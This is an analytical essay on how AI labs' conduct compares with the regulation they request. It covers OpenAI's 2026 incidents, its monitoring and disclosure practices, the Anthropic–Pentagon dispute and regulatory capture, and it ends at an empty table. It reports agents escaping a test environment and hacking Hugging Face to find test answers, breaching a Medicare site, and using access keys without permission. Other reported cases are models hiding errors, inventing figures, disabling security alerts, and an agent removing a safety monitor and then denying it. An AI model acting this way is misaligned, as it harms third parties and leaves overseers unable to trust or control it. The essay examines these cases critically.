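### The break-in and the warnings before it

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It intended the models to work in isolation, but they escaped the test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main intrusion to July 10–12 and attributes it mostly to a research model the company never intended to release.

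Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. It announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were involved. OpenAI says it received its own alert on July 19, connected it to the attack on July 20, and went public on July 21. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, also puts Hugging Face first, but reports that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face "weeks later". That timing can't be right if OpenAI's dates are correct, because only eleven days passed between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's announcement.

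OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it had missed warning signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and internet access that the company had not allowed. On July 5 security staff began investigating an outage that the agents had caused, fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not grasp the significance of what the other team had seen. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

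The company then changed its own practices. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says these changes took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Outsiders can't check how much work or delay was involved, but if the company had only wanted to look responsible, it could have stopped at the LinkedIn post.

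### Incident reporting

OpenAI made its clearest request on September 9, when Lehane wrote that companies should have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" if a model in development or testing bypasses another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but did not specify which ones.

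A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked companies whether they had a written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities if a model proved too dangerous to release under their own rules. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind pointed to a written but weak promise in its framework, which says the company aims to share relevant information with governments in such cases.

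OpenAI's answer sounds worse than it was, because the question concerned models that cross a danger threshold, not incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, does contain a procedure for incidents. Staff investigate, check whether any law requires a report, and consider whether other outreach is "advisable". OpenAI had committed in writing to report incidents when the law required it, and left other disclosures to its own judgement. It sometimes chose to disclose more. In August it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra before releasing the model, which is close to the situation the institute had asked about.

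California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in. The law's 15-day reporting deadline generally applies when a loss of control leads to injury or damage, and it shortens to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI was right that the law had a gap, and it had disclosed the incident anyway. But it could have committed itself to reporting such incidents while it waited for legislators to act.

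OpenAI was far from prompt in notifying Australia of an incident there. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking up health spending for an internal test got past access controls on a statistics site belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, during a review begun partly because of Hugging Face. On September 10, the day after Lehane called for prompt notice, it told the government by emailing a public mailbox for such disclosures. Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts.

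The breach seems to fall under the duty OpenAI was proposing, because it happened during an evaluation and the agent worked around another organisation's controls and reached non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI could argue that aggregate statistics and file names aren't "material", since neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. But a system's owner can't judge how serious an intrusion was until the company reports it to them. OpenAI's wording sets no deadline, and an email to a public mailbox is a written notice, so the rule might not have changed much in this case.

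OpenAI's handling of a German wiki is harder to defend. Agents took over the site in the spring and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for sharing such events and that it was "past time" to define some. That reply has some merit, because a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any reporting category in the EU's code of practice, as TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. It might not have fitted OpenAI's proposed duty either, which depends on security controls and confidential information. But OpenAI could have disclosed the incident without a standard.

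On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what people intended, along with six examples. In one, a model wrote itself notes about hiding errors from users. In another, a model used someone's access key without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates OpenAI discovered these cases and says the company now plans to publish such reports faster, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

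The delays can be worked out from the published dates:

| Case | OpenAI knew | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 19–20 | The public, July 21 | 1–2 days |
| German wiki | Weeks before the press report | The public, early September, through Reuters | Weeks |
| Medicare site | August | Australia's government, September 10 | 10–40 days |
| Five of the six September cases | May 25 to August 9 | The public, September 16 | 38–114 days |
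| Weakened monitoring | October 3 and 6 | The public, October 20 | 14–17 days |

OpenAI disclosed attacks fastest when the victim had already announced them. When nobody outside OpenAI knew, it took weeks or months. That changed with the October cases, which it published within 17 days even though it named no affected outside party. This improvement came after OpenAI had written a rule for itself. However, the September report left out the Medicare breach, which Albanese made public the following week. OpenAI may have had good reason to wait, because the Australian investigation had only just begun.

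The new framework is also broader than the California amendment OpenAI had requested. The amendment would not have covered hidden notes or invented figures, because they don't compromise a third party's confidential information. So by October OpenAI was voluntarily reporting some things it hadn't asked California to make compulsory.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before release. In the same survey, OpenAI said outsiders had finished their safety tests after the model was already in broad use within the company. At least one other company said its outside tests had come before internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. OpenAI had told the institute that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside a lab, where it might copy itself to outside computers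 or sabotage research. OpenAI had also said it was speeding up its work on the problem.

OpenAI wrote in July that it had paused the internal deployment of a new model after several incidents and had used the failures to build tests that later led to safer behaviour. In August it paused some internal work on Astra until it had strengthened security. By September, OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal deployment.

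This evaluation gate addresses part of the criticism by moving some testing ahead of broad internal use. But Lehane's description does not mention outside testers, so their testing may still come afterwards. It is also unclear how well the gate works. In early October, a GPT-6 Astra agent that had presumably passed it removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

OpenAI did not ask legislators to require a check before internal use like its own. Lehane called for national requirements for testing and independent assessment but did not say whether they should apply before internal use. The governance framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law covers internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI does somewhat more before internal use than it advocates, but neither its practice nor its proposals include outside testing at that stage.

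Neither the gate nor outside tests before release would necessarily have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind it, so a test tied to release might never have happened. The agents also escaped during an evaluation, which is the step a gate requires. The relevant safeguard was monitoring models during training and evaluation, which OpenAI asked California to require.

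### Monitoring

When OpenAI made that request on August 21, TNW noted that the company hadn't said whether it would monitor models during training if California refused. Five days later, OpenAI matched its request on this point by requiring monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the rule covered every use with tools.

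OpenAI had earlier described its monitoring in more reassuring terms than its practice justified. It told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that its system ran across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". In August it said that before the incident it had been monitoring "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use and many of its main training runs. Both statements may be true, since "standard" could exclude some deployments. But a reader of the survey would not have known that OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills without these monitors.

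The October disclosures showed that the new rule had gaps too. On October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system and switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It had taken an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission to do this. Three days later OpenAI discovered that the Astra agent had removed the monitor while moving a program and then told the human programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

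Lehane had described Astra's monitoring as "universal" only a month earlier, which was evidently an overstatement. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company was developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI also promised stricter requirements.

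The reports don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI chose to drop the monitoring, and OpenAI published the failures itself, so these cases differ from a company quietly ignoring its own rule. But OpenAI had given agents enough access to disable the systems meant to detect misbehaviour, a serious flaw in a safeguard that it wants the law to require. The agents were doing ordinary coding work, whereas the amendment OpenAI proposed for California covered training and evaluation. Lehane's September article went further by including internal use in the monitoring system that OpenAI was building and hoped would inform federal policy.

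### Why did OpenAI change its position?

One explanation is that OpenAI wanted to raise its rivals' costs. If so, we would expect it to have asked for rules that it could afford and its competitors could not. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that wider monitoring duties would require more staff, technology and committees, and could become a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often can't.

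To use invented numbers, if monitoring cost every covered company $25 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $25 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $500 million. But SB 53 places its main duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so a start-up below that threshold would pay nothing. Companies that run more agents also need more computing power to monitor them, so the largest labs would pay much of the total.

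In September OpenAI asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers, and said that safety rules should not become a way to restrict open models. A company trying to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. The rules might still burden OpenAI's large rivals, some of which may have weaker monitoring. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by TNW doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. But a sincere supporter of regulation would also want careless rivals to adopt safeguards, so the burden on rivals is poor evidence of a hidden motive.

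A second explanation is that OpenAI expected regulation and wanted to influence it. If so, it would support bills that were likely to pass anyway, prefer narrow versions and ask for the same rules everywhere. Lehane more or less described this strategy in May. The September endorsements also fit this explanation, because all four California bills had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them on the day OpenAI announced its support, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so those two endorsements came too late to matter much.

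The August request also partly fits this explanation. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its proposal 18 days later, when California's legislative session had only days left, and it defined the incidents to monitor narrowly. A company risks very little by asking for a law that probably can't pass in time. But this explanation doesn't account for the paused training or for OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois, since OpenAI could have pressed for a law like California's without them.

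The third explanation is that OpenAI learned from the incidents. If so, its requests should come after them and address the same failures, and its own practice should change too. The August request closely matches this pattern, since it covers models in training and evaluation, break-ins at other organisations, and monitoring, all of which were central to the July incident. OpenAI then adopted the monitoring itself within days.

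OpenAI supported audits two months before the break-in, so learning from the break-in can't explain that support. Lehane attributed the September endorsements to the jump in capabilities, which is also a kind of learning but is harder for outsiders to check. The German wiki and Medicare site incidents are stronger evidence against this explanation. By August, OpenAI had already had a victim discover its agents first, yet it still took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare site and did not disclose the wiki incident until a news agency had.

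An expectation of regulation explains most of what OpenAI said before the break-in and the timing of its September endorsements. Learning explains the August request and the new safeguards better than either of the other two explanations. OpenAI could have had both motives and a commercial one, since it was preparing to go public and investors would want to know that it could control its models.

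The October disclosures are the best sign that the change went beyond lobbying, because OpenAI could probably have kept those cases private. However, its lawyers may also have advised it to be open, since California's attorney general was reportedly investigating the Hugging Face hack by then, and 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence.

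## How do the incentives of companies differ from those of states?

Pressure on OpenAI from investors, rivals and governments in 2026 helps explain why a lab's conduct can differ from what it asks of lawmakers. Governments face pressures of their own, and the US government has reversed itself on AI at least as often as the labs have.

### What moves a lab and what moves a state

| | A lab | A state |
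|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors, customers and, for some labs, a share sale | Economic growth |
| Rivals | Other labs, including makers of cheaper open models | Other states, especially military rivals |
| People it can't afford to lose | Staff, recruits and customers | Voters |
| Rules that bind it | Contracts, liability and the law | Its own courts, and treaties it has accepted |

Frontier models cost so much to train that labs depend on investors and cloud companies, which expect a return. Going public adds to this pressure because the share price can then respond every day to the company's decisions. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the most any company has raised in a public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. By the next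 morning they had briefly fallen to within 50 cents of the offer price, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Safety can be in a company's financial interest. Customers want reliable products, companies may have to pay for harm they cause, and safety-minded researchers can leave to work elsewhere. But these pressures are weakest for rare disasters, which could cost far more than any company could pay.

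Governments have to weigh safety against growth. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers asked governments and other groups for their priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others chose safety. The EU has also postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

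### Who can bind whom

A legislature can require every lab under its jurisdiction to test its models, which would solve the labs' collective-action problem within that country. No authority can impose such a rule on all states. A government that restrains its own labs has to hope that rival governments will do the same, or persuade them to sign a verifiable treaty. A government's own courts can restrain it, as the Pentagon found in 2026, but they have no authority over rival governments.

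According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), governments in this position tend to adopt the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers down, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri disputes all three, and on the first points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that dismantles its safeguards for a lead of a few months may therefore lose that lead as well.

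This argument is weaker if AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, because even a short lead might then be decisive. But that would also make it more dangerous to go without oversight.

Companies encourage governments to see AI as a competition with rival states. In their 2025 submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". A lab that wants fewer rules can appeal to a government's fear of its rivals, and the government has reason to listen if it wants faster progress.

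States met often in the summer of 2026. All 193 UN members took part in the Geneva dialogue, though the UN has so far authorised only one more session. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains. Tanner and colleagues report nothing from these meetings that would limit how any country's labs train frontier models.

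### How norms spread among states

States sometimes accept limits that no one can force on them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how this happens. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life cycle into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had seen the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, which persuaded armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work through. Many norms never get beyond this stage.

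If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Governments then adopt it even without pressure at home, because they want to be legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Habit helps, and so does professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as what to do.

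Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, but it also matters which states adopt it. A ban on land mines needed support from countries that made or used them, so British and French support in 1997 mattered more than support from states with no mines. For frontier AI, the critical states are the US and China. The UN's scientific panel estimates that they have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If a hundred other countries agreed on a limit, it would affect only a small part of frontier development.

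The first stage applies fairly well to companies. Anthropic acted as a norm entrepreneur when it published the first safety framework in 2023, and the Seoul summit provided an organisation through which the idea could spread. Activists can also press companies directly. Finnemore and Sikkink mention a campaign against McDonald's foam sandwich boxes.

The spread of frameworks after Seoul looks like a small cascade, and labs' wish to seem respectable probably contributed to it. But a lab's peers are also its competitors, so it may lose business by following a norm that they ignore. A legislature can also order labs to comply instead of persuading them, as California did when it made frameworks compulsory.

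Internalisation has progressed least. Leading labs now routinely publish frameworks, but stopping when the safeguards aren't ready has not become normal practice. Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so, and the companies are still arguing about when they would. The most promising route for labs is through professions, because labs depend on a small group of researchers who share training and move between employers. This route works only while those researchers have influence inside the company, which OpenAI's Superalignment team evidently lacked.

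### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic. During negotiations in early 2026, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its Claude models: fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company considered today's models too unreliable for such weapons and regarded such surveillance as a violation of Americans' rights.

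Both limits were narrow. The first would lapse if models became reliable enough, and the second didn't protect anyone outside the US.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared. He gave the company until 5:01 pm on February 27 to agree (ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). Otherwise, the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk.

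Finnemore and Sikkink argue that people show a norm exists when they feel obliged to justify themselves, as American officials did when they explained why they still needed land mines in Korea. By this reasoning, Parnell would have had no reason to disclaim mass surveillance and autonomous weapons if nobody thought them wrong. The Pentagon accepted the norm, at least in public, but did not accept that a supplier had the right to enforce it.

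A serious argument for that position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and that an army can't easily plan around a supplier's views on what the army should do. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said the two exceptions concerned broad categories of use. However, a supplier is normally free to refuse a contract, and "lawful" is a weak limit where the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

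Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower and, by Amodei's reading, covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on August 27 as illegal retaliation for the company's criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that an internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level.

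Lin also found the government's conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, and officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

An appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

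The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and safety frameworks often depend on these refusals. If such restrictions can make a supplier a security risk, a lab that wants military contracts has a reason to build in fewer.

A presidential memorandum of June 5 adds to that incentive by ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Before the designation, leaders from defence, business and technology warned in an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation that Congress intended that power to be used against foreign adversaries, not American firms that decline to remove safeguards.

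### What refusing cost

The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4% of the $14 billion in annual revenue Anthropic was on course for in February. By May, Anthropic was on course for more than $47 billion. The dispute also won the company customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order, while some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

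Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. The Congressional Research Service notes that some defence contractors dropped Claude at first and others waited to see what happened.

Amodei's refusal looked much more damaging to Anthropic in advance than it did later. When he refused, the company knew that the Pentagon might label it a supply chain risk, but not that customers would rally to it or that a judge would intervene. Whether an act is a costly signal, meaning one that an insincere company would avoid because of the harm to itself, depends on the harm expected at the time. The later share sale therefore doesn't show that Anthropic risked little by refusing.

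### OpenAI's agreement

On the day of Trump's order, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its red lines were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also said it opposed Anthropic's designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that permits use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says the only known rule specifically regulating such weapons is the department's own policy, not an act of Congress. The Pentagon could therefore loosen the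 limit by changing its policy.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the policies as they stood when it signed. The published text partly supports this, since it gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons but not in the sentence about human control. This soon mattered, because the June 5 memorandum required the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

The surveillance clause was also weak at first. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that OpenAI staff insisted the agreement didn't allow bulk analysis of Americans' data bought from brokers, but the original text didn't mention such data. On March 2 OpenAI added language forbidding "deliberate" monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. These changes were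 a real improvement, although "deliberate" is open to interpretation.

OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. It runs the models in its own cloud, controls and updates their safeguards, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It argues that autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract doesn't provide. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI may be able to see more of what the military does with its models than Anthropic could. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. But The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has no proof that OpenAI's limits hold, and outsiders can't inspect a classified system.

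OpenAI says it can change the safeguards on models that the military is using, which is close to what the appeals court said the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes". Its main objection therefore seems to have been to a supplier's veto, more than to built-in restrictions.

### Claude in wartime

Anthropic's limits did not keep Claude out of military operations. American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that they were still using it in the bombing of Iran a month after Trump's order. Amodei had offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition so that troops wouldn't lose them during a war.

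Anthropic had not promised to stay out of war, and people who expected it to because of its focus on safety were mistaken. As far as anyone outside can tell, its conduct was consistent with the two limits it had published.

As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic describes. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the contract terms.

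### Earlier bans on military work

Anthropic's refusal stood out partly because other labs had already given up broader restrictions. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a Google colleague justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

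OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity. Meta's terms for its open Llama models also barred military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors.

Google adopted its ban under pressure from its staff and reversed it after the other pressures on it changed. Rival labs were seeking government work, and politicians increasingly treated AI as a contest with China. The companies' bans ended when military work had become more attractive and more acceptable, so they are poor evidence that the companies had internalised them, although a company can sincerely change its mind about defence, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

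The reversals continued in 2026. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. OpenAI says it remains unwilling to remove key safeguards for national security work. Both can be true, depending on which safeguards it considers key. By May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems.

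### The US government's reversals

The White House got voluntary safety commitments from the labs in 2023, and that October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. In Paris the next month, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. After Congress declined to block state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

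The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation, but in June 2026 it took one of the most drastic steps any government has taken against an AI product. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Commerce lifted the ban on June 30.

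The administration and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the export controls. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that unlocked its full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details on their first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

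Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and it repeated that request in the same statement. It objected that this order lacked a clear legal process and technical evidence. These positions are consistent, because a company can support a power and still object to how it is used. But a company will usually find the evidence against its own product weak, so its support for such a power is more convincing if it also accepts a process that could rule against it.

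The government kept contradicting itself in the autumn. In September Trump had dinner with Amodei. On October 27 Anthropic announced a wider agreement that offers civilian agencies a 40% discount on Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The next day Michael repeated the Pentagon's accusation on television while Anthropic's shares were falling, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon complained that the administration needed to coordinate its message.

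Part of this resembles Brunsson's divided organisation, with the Pentagon, Commerce and civilian purchasers each pursuing their own aims. But Trump made several of the conflicting statements himself. As a result, no one can promise the labs how Washington will treat a safeguard next year, which weakens the case for waiting for federal rules.

### Chinese developers and their government

Chinese developers have less room to disagree with their government in public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The developers' public positions therefore tend to match official policy, but this consistency is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had a choice.

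Chinese companies don't always defer to the state. Z.ai's chief executive endorsed a ban on superintelligence that Beijing hadn't adopted. ByteDance has set up an alignment and preparedness team to study the risks of more capable systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The company may have done so to please regulators, to make better products or because its researchers are worried.

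American labs can sue their government, and Anthropic won one of its cases. But the difference is smaller than it looks in military work, because an American lab that repeatedly restricts how the government uses its models now risks losing its contracts.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Critics accuse both companies that oppose rules and companies that ask for them of doing this. Either accusation can be right, because a company may profit from having no rule or from having one that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company.

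In interviews, 17 specialists in AI policy were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasised certain goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the capture of academic research. These findings reflect informed opinion and don't measure how much any law changed.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Reporters therefore described such behaviour often, about two and a half times per article on average, but the count doesn't show how often it succeeded. One would also expect to find more of it in articles about contested laws and summits.

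Industry influence on academics is harder to see than lobbying. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that most computer science faculty have at some point taken money from, or worked for, large technology companies. It warns that calls for more evidence can serve the "deny and delay" strategy that other industries used to postpone regulation. But people with industry ties also know the most about the technology, and some calls for evidence are sound. The paper's criticism is strongest when researchers don't disclose their interests, because readers then can't take them into account.

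The charge that companies want rules for their own benefit became prominent in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, which is a good answer to the claim about start-ups.

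The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to make a similar criticism. Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the bans because they sold alcohol illegally. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A lab that warns of disaster and sells the leading product could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. But the theory explains who benefits from a rule, not whether the rule is wise, since alcohol could be harmful even if bootleggers profited from the bans.

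The charge is more plausible when the rivals are large or foreign. OpenAI reportedly supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which would do it little harm and slow the makers of cheaper open models. Kristy Loke of King's College London told Tom's Hardware that the labs' timing was "very suspicious", because they were calling for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. Loke also believes their safety concerns are genuine. Chip controls could serve both commercial and safety motives, since a country that slows its own labs has reason to slow its rival's too.

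Developers of open models, who can't recall weights they have published, have a related complaint about rules that only closed labs could meet. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears a "safety cartel" in which the largest firms decide which risks, and so which competitors, are acceptable. The main reply, from Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire, is that anyone can remove an open model's refusals and publish the result, and that the harm from such versions outweighs their value to security researchers. A restriction can therefore help closed labs while also addressing a real danger.

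*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who rush to regulate AI expose the public to capture, because the industry moves quickly, has most of the money and knows far more than its regulators. The same conditions help companies that want to delay regulation, since a government that can't test a model itself must take the developer's word that no rule is needed. Governments can reduce this dependence by employing their own experts. The US institution for this, CAISI, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of its early-access scheme, gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, and didn't mention testing.

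## How can an outsider tell whether a company holds a norm or performs it?

Governments, customers, journalists and most researchers often have to take a developer's word for what happens inside the company. None of them can see whether staff treat a rule as binding. Five tests can help them look for signs that would be unlikely if the rule were only for show. A company could pass any one of these tests without having internalised the norm.

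| Test | What a pass suggests | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
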